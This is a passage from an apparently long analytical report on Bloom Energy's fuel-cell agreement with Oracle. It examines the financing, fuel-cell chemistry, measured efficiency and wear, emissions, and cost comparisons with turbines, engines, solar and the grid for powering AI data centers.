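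Even in April, other factors probably helped raise Bloom's stock price. Oracle's shares rose nearly 13% at the same time, according to Benzinga. Oracle is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so that rise added tens of billions to its value, far more than the entire fuel-cell order could cost. Good news about AI or about Oracle may have lifted both stocks.

The size of Bloom's rise also suggests that investors expected orders from other customers. With about 280 million shares outstanding, a rise of $26 or $27 a share added about $7.4 billion to Bloom's market value. At Bloom's second-quarter gross margin on products, 36.5%, equipment sales for the full 2.8 GW would earn $2.6 billion to $3.8 billion before overheads and tax, plus something from maintenance contracts.

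None of this is strong evidence about whether Oracle will get its power. Investors were valuing Bloom's future profits, and they hadn't seen the master services agreement either.

### The circular-financing objection

Critics of AI deals often object that suppliers and customers finance each other, which makes demand look larger than it is. Here, Bloom gave Oracle a warrant, Oracle announced a large order, the order lifted Bloom's shares, and Oracle gained from the rise. Almost exactly half of Bloom's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 also came from related parties, including the Brookfield ventures that Bloom partly owns.

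The warrant gave Oracle a financial interest in good news about Bloom. Between April 9 and May 1, Oracle received the warrant, joined in announcing the 2.8 GW agreement, assigned up to 2.45 GW to Project Jupiter and exercised the warrant. Its potential gain on the warrant rose by about $400 million between April 13 and May 1. An "up to" figure can lift a supplier's shares without committing the customer to buy that much, so the 2.8 GW and 2.45 GW figures deserve some skepticism.

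There is no evidence that Oracle chose fuel cells or timed its announcements to profit from the warrant, and the size of the gain makes it unlikely. The $626 million gain is less than 0.4% of Project Jupiter's reported $165 billion cost, and Oracle would be foolish to choose an unsuitable power source for a campus that size to make a quick profit on Bloom's shares. The gain also covers at most about a fifth of the estimated value of the first 1.2 GW.

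Little of that money appears to come from Bloom. Bloom says it put about $23 million into the Brookfield ventures in the first half of 2026, while its sales to related parties were $376 million. Brookfield, lenders or other investors must have supplied most of the cash. Bloom's growth didn't depend on those sales, since its revenue from other customers rose from $378 million in the first quarter to $1,063 million in the second.

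The demand looks mostly real, but much of it may depend on the same few companies. Brookfield's ventures can afford fuel cells for Oracle's sites only if Oracle pays for the power or the equipment, and Oracle expects much of its future income to come from OpenAI. If OpenAI cut back, Oracle could need fewer fuel cells just as Bloom's other AI customers were cutting their orders, and Bloom would then have trouble finding other buyers.

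## How Bloom's fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity

The fuel cells Oracle buys will all use the same basic process, which Bloom has proved at more than a thousand sites. There is less evidence that the cells stay efficient for as long as Bloom says, or that thousands of them can power an AI campus without the grid.

### From the gas pipe to an electric current

Bloom's standard product is the Energy Server, a row of cabinets about 29 feet long that produces 325 kilowatts (kW). The main cabinets are one that cleans and distributes the gas, several power modules that hold the fuel cells, and an inverter that converts their output for the customer (Bloom Energy, 2025).

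Filters first remove the sulfur compounds that utilities add to natural gas so that people can smell leaks. Sulfur would damage the catalysts in the cells.

The cleaned gas is mostly methane, CH₄. Hot steam breaks it up in a process called reforming:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

The carbon monoxide (CO) can react with more steam to make more hydrogen:

CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

Reforming absorbs heat, which the hot cells give off anyway.

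Each cell is a thin ceramic sheet, the electrolyte, with an electrode on either side. Air flows past one electrode, the cathode, where oxygen molecules pick up electrons and become oxygen ions:

2O₂ + 8e⁻ → 4O²⁻

The electrolyte is mainly zirconium oxide, with scandium oxide added to create gaps in the crystal. At high temperature, oxygen ions can cross the electrolyte by hopping from gap to gap, but gas molecules and electrons can't get through. Scandium oxide is the material at issue in the dispute over Bloom's Chinese suppliers.

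On the fuel side, at the anode, the ions combine with hydrogen and release their extra electrons:

4H₂ + 4O²⁻ → 4H₂O + 8e⁻

The electrons can return to the cathode only through an outside wire, and their flow is the electric current. It always runs in the same direction, so it is direct current (DC). Adding all the reactions together gives

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O + electricity + heat.

The anode makes four molecules of water for each molecule of methane, and reforming needs only two. The system can therefore supply its own steam and needs outside water only to start up.

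A single cell produces only about 0.7 volts (Bunnell, 2018, *Hazardous Waste Issues Presented by Fuel Cells*), so manufacturers connect many in series to form a stack. Electronics in the power modules then steady the voltage. For most customers, the inverter turns the direct current into alternating current (AC), the kind the grid supplies. Its output in the US is usually 480 volts.

### Why carbon dioxide comes out but little NOx does

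The overall equation is the same as for burning methane, so each molecule of methane produces one molecule of carbon dioxide. A fuel cell can therefore emit less carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour than an engine or turbine only by getting more electricity from the same gas. Oracle's *Powering AI Data Centers* (2026), an explainer that Bloom wrote, lists sulfur oxides, nitrogen oxides and particulates among the pollutants that fuel cells reduce, but not carbon dioxide.

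The nitrogen in nitrogen oxides (NOx) comes mostly from the air and reacts with oxygen in a hot flame. In a fuel cell, the electrolyte keeps nitrogen away from the fuel, and the air never gets as hot as a flame. Some fuel passes through the cells unused. Systems of this type usually oxidize it in a separate chamber for heat, which probably accounts for the remaining traces of NOx.

Bloom Energy's (2026) current data sheet gives NOx emissions of 0.003 pounds per megawatt-hour, or about 13 US tons a year for 1 GW at full output. California's air regulator has certified the current model, so this figure has better support than most of Bloom's claims. In Delaware, a 2.6 MW site may emit 0.019 tons of NOx a year, according to the state environment department's notice *Bloom Energy Air Quality Permit Hearing* (DNREC). That works out at 0.0017 pounds per megawatt-hour, the same figure that Bloom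 Energy (2023) gave in an earlier data sheet. The state probably based the limit on Bloom's number, which would make the permit weaker evidence than it looks.

The exhaust from the fuel side is also rich in carbon dioxide because it contains almost no nitrogen. Razvan Panati, a Bloom vice president, says it is about 62% carbon dioxide once the water is removed, compared with 4% for a gas turbine. That would make the carbon dioxide easier to capture, but Panati's *On-Site Power Using Solid Oxide Fuel Cells* shows that the standard system releases it into the air.

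### Efficiency and heat rate

Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity. Heat rate expresses the same thing as the fuel needed for each unit of electricity, so a lower number is better. One kilowatt-hour (kWh) equals 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), and therefore

efficiency = 3,412 ÷ heat rate in Btu per kWh.

Bloom's efficiency percentages look higher than many others because the company calculates them using the fuel's lower heating value (LHV). Burning natural gas produces water vapor, which would release more heat if it condensed. LHV excludes that heat, while the higher heating value (HHV) includes it. For natural gas, LHV is about 90% of HHV, so the same machine appears about 11% more efficient on an LHV basis. US customers generally pay for gas by its HHV.

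Bloom Energy's current data sheet lists an efficiency of 65% to 53% on an LHV basis and a heat rate of 5,811 to 7,127 Btu per kWh on an HHV basis. Those heat rates are equivalent to HHV efficiencies of 58.7% and 47.9%. The higher efficiency is for new cells, and Bloom says a standard performance test verified it. The lower one is an average since the unit started, so an old unit may be less efficient than that on a given day. Panati's figure for new cells, also from Bloom, is lower than the data sheet's, at 60% LHV or 54% HHV.

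Bloom's figures can be checked against readings from government meters, which Dhruv Patel of Hunterbrook compiled in July 2026. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund was still betting against Bloom at the time. The underlying data are public, but Hunterbrook selected which to use and did most of the calculations. Bloom didn't answer Patel's requests for comment. The table compares Bloom's figures with the results in Patel's *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?*

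| Fuel cells | Efficiency when new (HHV) | Efficiency later (HHV) |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's current data sheet | 58.7% | 47.9%, cumulative average |
| New York, 37 systems | 52.0% | Fell by 2.4 percentage points a year |
| California, 231 projects | 55.6% | 50.3% in year two, 47.9% in year five |
| Delaware, after a full replacement in 2019 | 52% | 47% by 2023, then 49% in May 2025 |
| Bukpyeong, South Korea, opened 2022 | 58% | 52% |
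| US federal data, 126 plants | 51% | 47% within two years |

Most of these systems are older than Bloom's current model. Bukpyeong, among the newest, started at a higher efficiency, almost exactly the figure on the data sheet, but still lost about six percentage points within a few years. For planning fuel supplies, the lower end of Bloom's range is realistic, unlike the upper end.

California's official evaluation, Verdant Associates' *2024 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2026), offers limited support. It found that fuel cells designed only for electricity met the state program's efficiency target on average. But the target is only about 40%, and the evaluation grouped fuel cells by type rather than by manufacturer.

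### Stack wear, replacement and waste

A stack deteriorates because years of high temperature change its materials and raise its electrical resistance, so more of the fuel's energy turns into heat. At first the unit uses more gas to make the same power, and eventually it can't reach its rated output.

Replacing just the stacks restores the plant's performance. Panati gives an average life of 1.9 years for Bloom's first-generation power modules and more than five years for the sixth generation. Bloom began deploying the sixth generation only in 2024, so the five-year figure must be a forecast. Bloom Energy (2019), defending its record against another short seller, Hindenburg Research, said that cells shipped from 2016 to 2018 would last 4.8 to 5.2 years on average.

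The New York systems appear to have shorter lives, based on their meter readings. Patel compared the readings with two efficiency thresholds from Bloom's contracts, both converted to HHV. The first, 46.9%, is a typical guaranteed efficiency. The second, 45.2%, comes from a 2025 contract with Fresno County, California, under which Bloom must repair or replace the system if its efficiency falls below that level. All 37 New York systems fell below the first threshold, after a median of 20 months. At their measured rates of decline, half would reach the second in under three years.

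Bloom has objected to the New York data before, arguing that the meters often missed a unit's best early weeks, that extra equipment at some sites lowered the readings, and that cumulative efficiency is the proper measure. After Patel allowed for the first two points, 30 of the 37 systems still fell below the guaranteed level within about four years. The third point is stronger because Bloom's guarantees generally apply to cumulative efficiency, and 82 of the 126 plants in the federal data were still above the guaranteed level on that measure.

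Patel underestimates stack life when he suggests roughly two years. A stack that drops below a guaranteed average can keep running, and the New York systems were heading for the repair threshold after nearly three years. But the slower decline in California after the first year may mean that Bloom was already replacing worn modules, which the data don't record. A life of three to five years fits the evidence best. A 1 GW plant would then need 200 to 333 MW of replacement stacks every year.

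Bloom's accounts also show that wear is costing it more. Its current warranty liability, the amount it expects to pay customers soon under its guarantees, rose from $20.0 million at the end of 2025 to $77.8 million six months later. According to Patel, Bloom attributed higher guarantee costs to "the effects of fleet degradation."

Spent stacks go back to Bloom's Delaware plant for overhaul. The company says it recycles and reuses 98% of the materials there, according to Delaware Business Now's *Bloom Energy marks 10th anniversary in Newark* (2023).

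The sulfur filters are more troublesome because they also collect benzene, a toxic component of natural gas. Bunnell, an engineer at Connecticut's environmental agency, wrote that filters last from three months to two years and that a site can produce hundreds or thousands of pounds of this waste at a time. The US Environmental Protection Agency treats a removable filter as hazardous waste once someone disconnects it. North Carolina fined Apple more than $40,000 over the handling of waste from Bloom fuel cells at its data center. Disposal is manageable, since Indiana had already accepted one recycler's process as exempt from the hazardous-waste rules. But a gigawatt-scale plant would need a permanent operation to change and ship filters.

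### Gas and carbon dioxide for 1 GW

A plant producing 1 GW, or 1,000,000 kW, around the clock makes

1,000,000 kW × 24 hours = 24,000,000 kWh per day.

With new cells at Bloom's best heat rate, it needs

24,000,000 kWh × 5,811 Btu per kWh = 139,464 million Btu per day.

Verdant Associates use an energy content of 1,036.6 Btu (HHV) per cubic foot of gas, so the daily volume is

139,464 million Btu ÷ 1,036.6 Btu per cubic foot ≈ 134.5 million cubic feet.

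Over a year the plant uses

139,464 million Btu × 365 ≈ 50.9 million million Btu.

Each million Btu of natural gas produces 0.05307 metric tons of carbon dioxide. The annual total is

50.9 million × 0.05307 ≈ 2.70 million metric tons.

Repeating the calculation with higher heat rates shows the effect of wear. The last row uses the original Delaware fleet's average efficiency of about 44% from 2015 to 2019.

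| Condition of the cells | Heat rate, Btu per kWh | Gas per day, million cubic feet | Carbon dioxide per year, million metric tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, from the data sheet | 5,811 | 134.5 | 2.70 |
| Lifetime average, from the data sheet | 7,127 | 165.0 | 3.31 |
| Delaware's first fleet, 2015–2019 | 7,755 | 179.5 | 3.61 |

By Bloom's own figures, the plant needs 23% more gas on average over its life than at the start, so a pipeline sized for new cells would be too small. The carbon totals leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

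### Combining units and keeping spares

Each Energy Server is rated at 325 kW. Ten servers form a 3.25 MW "stamp", and eight stamps form a block of about 25 MW. One gigawatt takes 3,077 servers, and the 2.45 GW maximum at Project Jupiter would take about 7,540. Bloom's diagrams show six 65 kW power modules in each server, one more than it needs to reach its rating, so a server can probably lose one module and still produce full power.

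Small units also make spare capacity cheaper, because a plant with a few large generators has to allow for the loss of a whole machine. Suppose a campus needs 1 GW and each server is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. With 3,239 servers, the campus would have exactly enough power on average but would run short about half the time. About 40 more would raise the chance of having enough to 99.9%. The total, roughly 3,280, is 6.6% more than the campus would need if no server were ever out of service. Panati estimates that a 400 MW load needs about 10% extra for the same reliability.

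That calculation fails if the breakdowns have a common cause. A gas interruption or a fault in shared controls could stop thousands of servers together, and adding more servers wouldn't help. The calculation also assumes that every working server delivers its full rated output, which Bloom's past systems generally haven't done. Delaware's fleet averaged about 86% of its rated output over 13 years, and the median California project delivered 84%. Verdant Associates notes that customers often run generators according to their own needs, so low output doesn't always mean a fault. But low demand is a less likely explanation in Delaware, where the fleet supplies a utility.

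At Delaware's average, a steady 1 GW would require

1 GW ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16 GW of installed capacity.

Jupiter's 2.45 GW would deliver about 2.1 GW. Newer units may do better. A system installed in New York in 2023 has averaged about 94%, but one site isn't enough to show how the whole generation will age.

Bloom advertises uptime of up to 99.998%, or about ten minutes without power a year. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the meter readings, because a plant can stay on while producing less than its rating. But on an off-grid campus, a shortfall in output can force computers to shut down, just as an outage can. Little public information exists about off-grid plants. The largest one in Panati's presentation is a 7.8 MW plant for Coherent, a semiconductor company. Project Jupiter would be more than 300 times as large.

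### Following AI's sudden changes in demand

Thousands of chips train an AI model together. They calculate at the same time, then many of them wait while they exchange results, so their power use falls and rises together. Bloom Energy says one server's demand can move between 15 and 30 kW within seconds, and a data center's by 50 to 100 MW. A large grid can absorb some of that change, but in an off-grid microgrid, the local equipment has to match all of it to keep the voltage within the range that computers tolerate.

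Fuel cells can't match an instant jump in power demand on their own, even though they have no heavy rotating parts to speed up. Gas takes time to reach the cells, and drawing too much current before it arrives can damage them. Bloom therefore adds supercapacitors, which store electric charge and can release it almost at once. Fuel cells respond within seconds, and supercapacitors cut the delay to milliseconds, according to Data Center Frontier's sponsored article *AI and Data Center Energy Demands*.

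When demand rises, the supercapacitors supply the difference while the fuel cells catch up. The fuel cells then carry the load and recharge the supercapacitors for the next jump. The amount of stored energy can be small. If a 325 kW server has to go from 40% to 100% of its output, the gap is 195 kW. If the fuel cells close it evenly over five seconds, the supercapacitors must supply

195 kW × 5 seconds ÷ 2 ≈ 488 kilojoules,

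or about 0.14 kWh. The five seconds are an assumption, but the power needed is close to the 200 kW supercapacitor module in Panati's diagram.

Batteries could do the same job, but frequent cycling wears them out. One pattern that Panati presents as a customer's AI load runs at 90% for 45 seconds, then at 10% for nine seconds. It repeats 1,600 times a day, or 584,000 times a year. Lithium-ion batteries typically last for thousands of full cycles. Shallow cycles do less harm, but supercapacitors still suit this pattern much better.

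Bloom Energy's *Load Following Solid Oxide Fuel Cell* (2024) describes a test of the method. Engineers connected one Energy Server to an adjustable resistor that imitated AI computers, then raised the load from 40% to 100% almost instantly. Bloom reports that the power stayed within several industry standards. Panati later showed voltage and frequency recordings from a test of the harsher 90%-to-10% pattern. Bloom also says that efficiency falls only from 54% at full load to 53% at 30% load.

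The company ran these tests itself with a single server, so they don't show whether thousands of inverters at a large campus could share each jump in demand without working against one another. It is also uncertain how quickly stacks wear when demand changes hundreds of thousands of times a year, because most of the units in the public meter data ran at a fairly steady output. Supercapacitors protect the cells from the fastest changes, but a nine-second drop may be long enough for the cells themselves to ramp down and back up.

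### What 800-volt direct current changes

Fuel cells produce direct current, which is what computer chips use. But a conventional data center distributes power as alternating current, so the fuel cells' output is converted to alternating current and then back to direct current near the chips, with transformers changing the voltage along the way. Every conversion wastes some energy and adds equipment that can fail.

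An 800-volt DC system removes several of those steps. Bloom's version skips the inverter and sends direct current from the fuel cells and supercapacitors to the computer racks, where converters reduce the voltage for the chips. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 100 kW rack draws about 1,850 amps at 54 volts, a common voltage inside AI racks, but 125 amps at 800 volts. Heat loss in a given cable rises with the square of the current, so an 800-volt system can use much thinner copper cables.

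Panati claims this arrangement improves efficiency by 7% to 10%, cuts capital costs by 35% and makes power ten times as available. He compares it with a whole chain of turbine, transformers and converters, so changing only the wiring of a fuel-cell plant would bring smaller gains. He expects the new data center designs within two years, so there is little operating experience to check his figures against.

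Distance limits the benefit on a large campus. One 25 MW block at 800 volts would produce 31,250 amps, far too much to send a long way economically. The fuel cells would have to stand close to the computers, or the plant would have to convert the power to high-voltage AC. Bloom offers an AC design at up to 34,500 volts. Converge Digest reports that Bloom described its systems as compatible with 800-volt designs when it and Oracle announced their agreement. Oracle can still use ordinary AC, so the campus doesn't have to wait for 800-volt equipment to use the fuel cells.

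## Choosing between the grid, gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

A developer who needs 500 MW or more by the end of 2028 usually can't get it from the grid or from new large turbines. The realistic choices are small turbines, gas engines and fuel cells. Fuel cells cost the most to buy, but a federal tax credit covers 30% of their price. They also arrive soonest and emit far less NOx. Their speed is worth paying for only if the site has its gas supply and permits in time.

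### How soon each source delivers, and at what price

The grid is normally the cheapest source for a developer who can wait, but few places can connect 500 MW within two years. A Virginia utility told Vantage Data Centers that it couldn't connect a new site for many years. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run the site on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month in late 2025, but approvals over the previous year barely exceeded one gigawatt (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, SemiAnalysis, 2025). Developers may also expect power too soon. In a survey for Bloom Energy's *2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026), utilities gave dates for power about one and a half to two years later than developers did.

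Large gas turbines are the most efficient option when they run in a combined cycle, in which the hot exhaust boils water to drive a second turbine, but they are also the hardest to get. Orders for gas turbines reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). By September 2026, the first open delivery slots were past 2030, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026). A developer can buy someone else's place in the queue, but in one such sale the total cost was 46% above the factory price. Building the plant then takes about two more years.

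The two main types of small turbine are aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and industrial turbines, which are simpler and designed for use on the ground. Crews can install an aeroderivative turbine in two to four weeks, but at the end of 2025 manufacturers were quoting 18 to 36 months for delivery. Waits have probably grown since then. S&P Global (2025) reported that Scott Strazik, who runs the turbine maker GE Vernova, told investors in October 2025 that customers were buying small turbines, despite their lower efficiency, as a bridge to larger ones.

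Gas engines work like car engines but can be more than 40 feet long. Utilities want turbines more than engines, so data center developers face less competition for engines. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Maintenance is the drawback. A 500 MW plant would need about 120 engines of that size, and if each needed minor service every 2,000 hours, the staff would do about ten services a week.

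In *Bloom is Powering the AI Revolution*, Bloom Energy says it can deploy hundreds of megawatts of fuel cells in six to nine months. It has come close to that pace at smaller sites, including Oracle's 55-day installation. The main objection is the price, which Pandey and colleagues put at $3,000 to $4,000 per kW, roughly twice the cost of small turbines or engines. In Axios's *In the AI boom, this energy company is suddenly flying high* (2026), Sridhar acknowledged the higher up-front cost but said fuel costs were comparable. A California operator told Patel that its Bloom project was fairly reliable but that it wouldn't buy more because of the price.

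AEP's order in Wyoming now looks cheaper than the $3,775 per kW calculated from Google's 702 MW contract. Introl's *Fuel Cells* puts the order at roughly 900 MW, and Holbrook and colleagues give the same size for the plant. That works out at

$2.65 billion ÷ 900,000 kW ≈ $2,940 per kW.

The plant would then have 28% more installed capacity than Google has contracted to use, presumably as spares and to allow for wear.

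Solar panels with batteries need no gas line or air permit, but an off-grid site needs a great many of them. Panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their rated output, so a steady 500 MW takes about 2,000 MW of panels. Storing enough power for 14 hours of night takes 7,000 MWh of batteries. A microgrid that Crusoe and Redwood Materials run for a data center in Nevada is much smaller, with 12 MW of solar and 63 MWh of batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup.

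The cost estimates in the table assume that the owner pays 10% of the purchase price each year to cover loans and investors' returns, that the plant runs at 85% of capacity, and that gas costs $4 per million Btu. For fuel cells at $3,500 per kW and Bloom's lifetime heat rate, that gives

capital: $350 per kW per year ÷ 7.446 MWh ≈ $47 per MWh

fuel: 7.127 million Btu × $4 ≈ $28.50 per MWh.

Delivery times and capital costs for small turbines, engines and fuel cells come from Pandey and colleagues, except the fuel cell delivery time of six to nine months, which is Bloom's own figure. The grid and solar figures, the price of large turbines and the efficiency of engines are rough estimates based on typical US values.

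| Source of power | Time to first power | Capital cost per kW | Capital and fuel per MWh | Efficiency (HHV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often several years | Varies by site | About $85, the full price | Not applicable |
| Large combined-cycle turbines | After 2030 for new orders | About $2,500 | $59 | About 54% |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | $66 | 30–36% |
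| Industrial turbines | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | $64 | 30–36% |
| Gas engines | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | $59 | About 40% |
| Fuel cells | 6–9 months | $3,000–4,000 | $76 | 48–59% |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years on a suitable site | About $8,300 | $111 | Not applicable |

The figures for the gas-fired options leave out maintenance, spare units and the pipeline, which is the only reason these options look cheaper than the grid. Pandey and colleagues conclude that on-site power often costs much more than grid power, mainly because a single plant needs so many spare units to match the grid's reliability. The US grid averages 99.93% availability, or about six hours without power a year.

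Sridhar's statement about fuel costs is correct. With gas at $4 per million Btu, fuel cells use about $13 less fuel per MWh than small turbines and about $3 more than a large combined-cycle plant. But gas would have to cost about $7 before the fuel savings over an aeroderivative turbine covered the fuel cells' higher purchase price, even without counting replacement stacks.

### Pollution, carbon, water and land

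NOx can decide how long a developer waits for a permit. In most of the US, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year if it ran continuously has to go through a federal review that can add years. Holbrook and colleagues use 0.10 grams of NOx per kWh as an example for generators with pollution controls. At that rate, a 500 MW plant emits

500 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 kg per MWh = 438,000 kg,

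or about 480 US tons, nearly twice the limit. At the rate on Bloom's data sheet, fuel cells of the same size emit about 7 tons. In Dallas and Houston, where ozone already exceeds federal standards, the limit for NOx is 25 tons, and 500 MW of fuel cells would still be well below it.

| Source of power | NOx from 500 MW, US tons per year | Carbon dioxide, metric tons per MWh | Water | Land or equipment for 500 MW |
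|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Emitted at distant plants | About 0.35 | Depends on those plants | Lines and a substation |
| Large combined-cycle turbines | Below 480 with similar controls | 0.34 | Heavy use with wet cooling, little with dry | One or two gas turbines and a steam turbine |
| Small turbines | About 480 | 0.55 | Some models inject water to limit NOx | 15–30 machines |
| Gas engines | About 480 | 0.45 | Little with radiators | About 120 engines |
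| Fuel cells | About 7 | 0.31–0.38 | None in normal operation | About 1,540 Energy Servers |
| Solar with batteries | None | None on site | Little | About 12,000 acres |

The equipment counts leave out spares. The claim about fuel cells' water use comes from the Bloom Energy (2026) data sheet. The solar estimate assumes six acres per megawatt, so the site would cover almost 19 square miles.

Fuel cells have a much smaller advantage on carbon dioxide than on NOx. Over their life they emit about 30% less carbon dioxide per MWh than small turbines, but slightly more than a new combined-cycle plant and about as much as the average US grid. A developer who chooses them over the grid therefore gets power sooner but reduces carbon emissions little or not at all.

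### The federal tax credit

Under Section 48E of the US tax code, the owner of a fuel-cell plant can subtract 30% of the plant's cost from federal income tax. Enki AI's *Bloom Energy SOFC Data Center Deals, $5 B Brookfield Partnership* describes this credit as a way to offset fuel cells' higher purchase price. The credit was meant for clean electricity, but a July 2025 tax law extended it to fuel cells that run on natural gas and whose construction begins after 2025. Gas turbines and engines get no equivalent credit.

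The credit lowers a price of $3,500 per kW to $2,450, which reduces the cost in the first table from about $76 to $61 per MWh. That is less than the cost for small turbines and close to the cost for engines. Maintenance probably still makes fuel cells the most expensive of the three, since Pandey and colleagues estimate that replacing stacks makes up about 65% of their servicing cost.

At AEP's price of $2,940 per kW, the credit would be worth about $1.1 billion on Oracle's contracted 1.2 GW and about $2.5 billion on the full 2.8 GW. If a Brookfield venture owns the equipment, the venture would get the credit instead of Oracle, though it could pass some of it on by charging Oracle less. Bloom may also capture part of the credit's value by charging more than it otherwise could.

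### Is power the bottleneck for AI?

According to abhayterminal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in late 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might later shift to chips. Evidence from some sites supports him. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the local utility couldn't supply them. Nebius, a cloud company, agreed to provide Microsoft with $17.4 billion of computing from a New Jersey site in nine stages. Seven of those depended on an on-site gas plant that had trouble getting an air permit, according to Cleanview. Nebius has since switched to 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells.

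Much of the other evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Bloom Energy's *AI Data Center Growth Hinges on Solving Both Power Constraints* (2026) reports that access to power is developers' biggest challenge and that 61% would bring their own if the grid couldn't meet their needs. Bloom says the survey had 156 respondents and hid Bloom's identity from them, which makes it better than most marketing surveys. But developers who say they would bring their own power may not go on to order generators.

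The queues for grid connections also exaggerate demand, because developers ask several utilities for power and then build at one site. In mid-2024, AEP's Ohio utility had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of that came from applicants who didn't control the land. A Texas law now requires anyone seeking a connection above 75 MW to disclose similar requests elsewhere, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *On-site Power for Data Centers Series* (2025). Turbine queues have the same problem, since some buyers have paid deposits without having a data center to power.

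*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grid still supplied most data centers in mid-2026, but forecasts that by 2028 on-site power will supply more than half of the data centers added each year. Cleanview, and separately Holbrook and colleagues, expect about 3 GW of data centers to be running on their own power by the end of 2026, which is a small base for that forecast. Microsoft found a site near Atlanta where the grid was reliable enough to do without on-site generators for its AI chips, so developers who can choose their location may not need them.

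Financing, labor shortages and local opposition also hold projects back. A power plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Lenders want a long-term customer before they finance it, while customers want a credible schedule before they sign. The same analysts expect a shortage of 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027, with electricians the largest trade. In Ohio, the city of Hilliard appealed the air permit for a 72.9 MW Bloom plant at an Amazon site in November 2025 and did not withdraw the appeal until 2026. Respondents to Bloom's June survey also called community scrutiny a growing barrier.

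Power is therefore a bottleneck for developers who need hundreds of megawatts quickly at a particular site. There is less evidence that it limits AI as a whole more than chips or money do. Power shortages can also have different causes, and Project Jupiter lacks gas and a permit rather than generators.

### What a quarter's delay costs

Suppose a developer can have 500 MW of fuel cells three months sooner than 500 MW of aeroderivative turbines. At the middle of each price range, the fuel cells cost

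($3,500 − $1,850) × 500,000 kW = $825 million

more. Pandey and colleagues estimate that renting out AI computing brings in $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, so a quarter's delay at 500 MW means

$11 billion × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ $1.4 billion

of missed revenue. The estimate fits Oracle's own business. If its $300 billion contract with OpenAI lasts five years, 4.5 GW of data centers would earn about $13 billion per gigawatt a year.

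Others give much higher figures. 董 reports that on Bloom's October earnings call, Sridhar quoted Nvidia's chief executive as saying that each quarter of delay costs a 1 GW data center $10 billion in revenue, which would be $5 billion for 500 MW. Holbrook and colleagues put the figure at up to $100 billion per gigawatt a year for a company that sells the output of its AI models, or up to $12.5 billion per quarter for 500 MW. Nvidia sells the chips and Bloom sells the fuel cells, so both have reason to make delay look expensive. The highest estimate also assumes that the AI company keeps the site busy at current prices. For a landlord such as Oracle, the rental figure is the right one to use.

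If the developer has already bought the chips, they lose value while they sit idle, and each quarter of delay costs almost the full $1.4 billion in revenue. If it can postpone buying them, it loses only the profit, which at a 30% margin, for example, is about $410 million per quarter. The fuel cells would then need to save six months to repay their extra price. The tax credit is worth $525 million on 500 MW at $3,500 per kW, which cuts the extra price to $300 million, less than one quarter's profit.

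Fuel cells can therefore be worth buying even at twice the price of turbines, as long as everything else the site needs is ready when they arrive. If the gas pipeline is finished a year after the fuel cells are delivered, the developer has paid extra for speed and gained nothing from it.

### Bloom's $3.6 billion claim

Bloom announced a larger saving on September 16, 2026 (date from Insider Monkey's *Bloom Energy (BE) Unveils a New Power Play for the AI Boom*). It says that fuel cells supplying 800-volt direct current can cut the cost of building a 1 GW AI data center, excluding computing equipment, by $3.6 billion, or 27%, and that the total cost of owning the data center would fall by $5.5 billion, or 9%, over five years.

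The percentages reveal the size of the data center's budget in Bloom's comparison:

$3.6 billion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $13.3 billion to build, without the computing equipment

$5.5 billion ÷ 0.09 ≈ $61 billion to own for five years.

A saving of $3.6 billion per gigawatt is $3,600 per kW, more than AEP paid for its fuel cells. Bloom is claiming, in effect, that a simpler electrical system would save enough to pay for the power plant. The saving depends heavily on how the comparison accounts for the generators. For example, if the developer buys electricity from a company that owns the fuel cells, the cost of the fuel cells moves from the construction budget to the electricity bill.

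Financing could account for most of the other $1.9 billion of savings, because borrowing $3.6 billion less at 10% interest would save $1.8 billion over five years. Wasting less electricity would save much less. Panati's upper estimate for the efficiency gain is 10%, which would save a 1 GW site running all year at $76 per MWh about $67 million a year, or $0.3 billion over five years.

*800 VDC Data Center Power* (Williams, 2026) explains that Bloom compares its system with a conventional data center that distributes alternating current. That may be the wrong comparison by the time a new campus opens. A developer can also take power from the grid or a turbine, convert it to 800-volt direct current once at the edge of the site, and save on copper and conversion equipment without buying fuel cells. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a gradual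 move from today's designs to hybrids and then to full 800-volt sites. Bloom's saving would be smaller compared with those newer designs, though its system would still need fewer conversions.

Williams also notes that nobody has independently verified the estimate and that high-voltage direct current needs special circuit breakers, updated codes and trained crews. Those costs are likely to be highest at the first few sites. Bloom's claim is weak support for the 2.8 GW agreement, which Oracle signed five months earlier, though it may be right for some future campus. Oracle would get little of the saving in any building with a conventional electrical system.

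### What developers are ordering, and why some chose fuel cells

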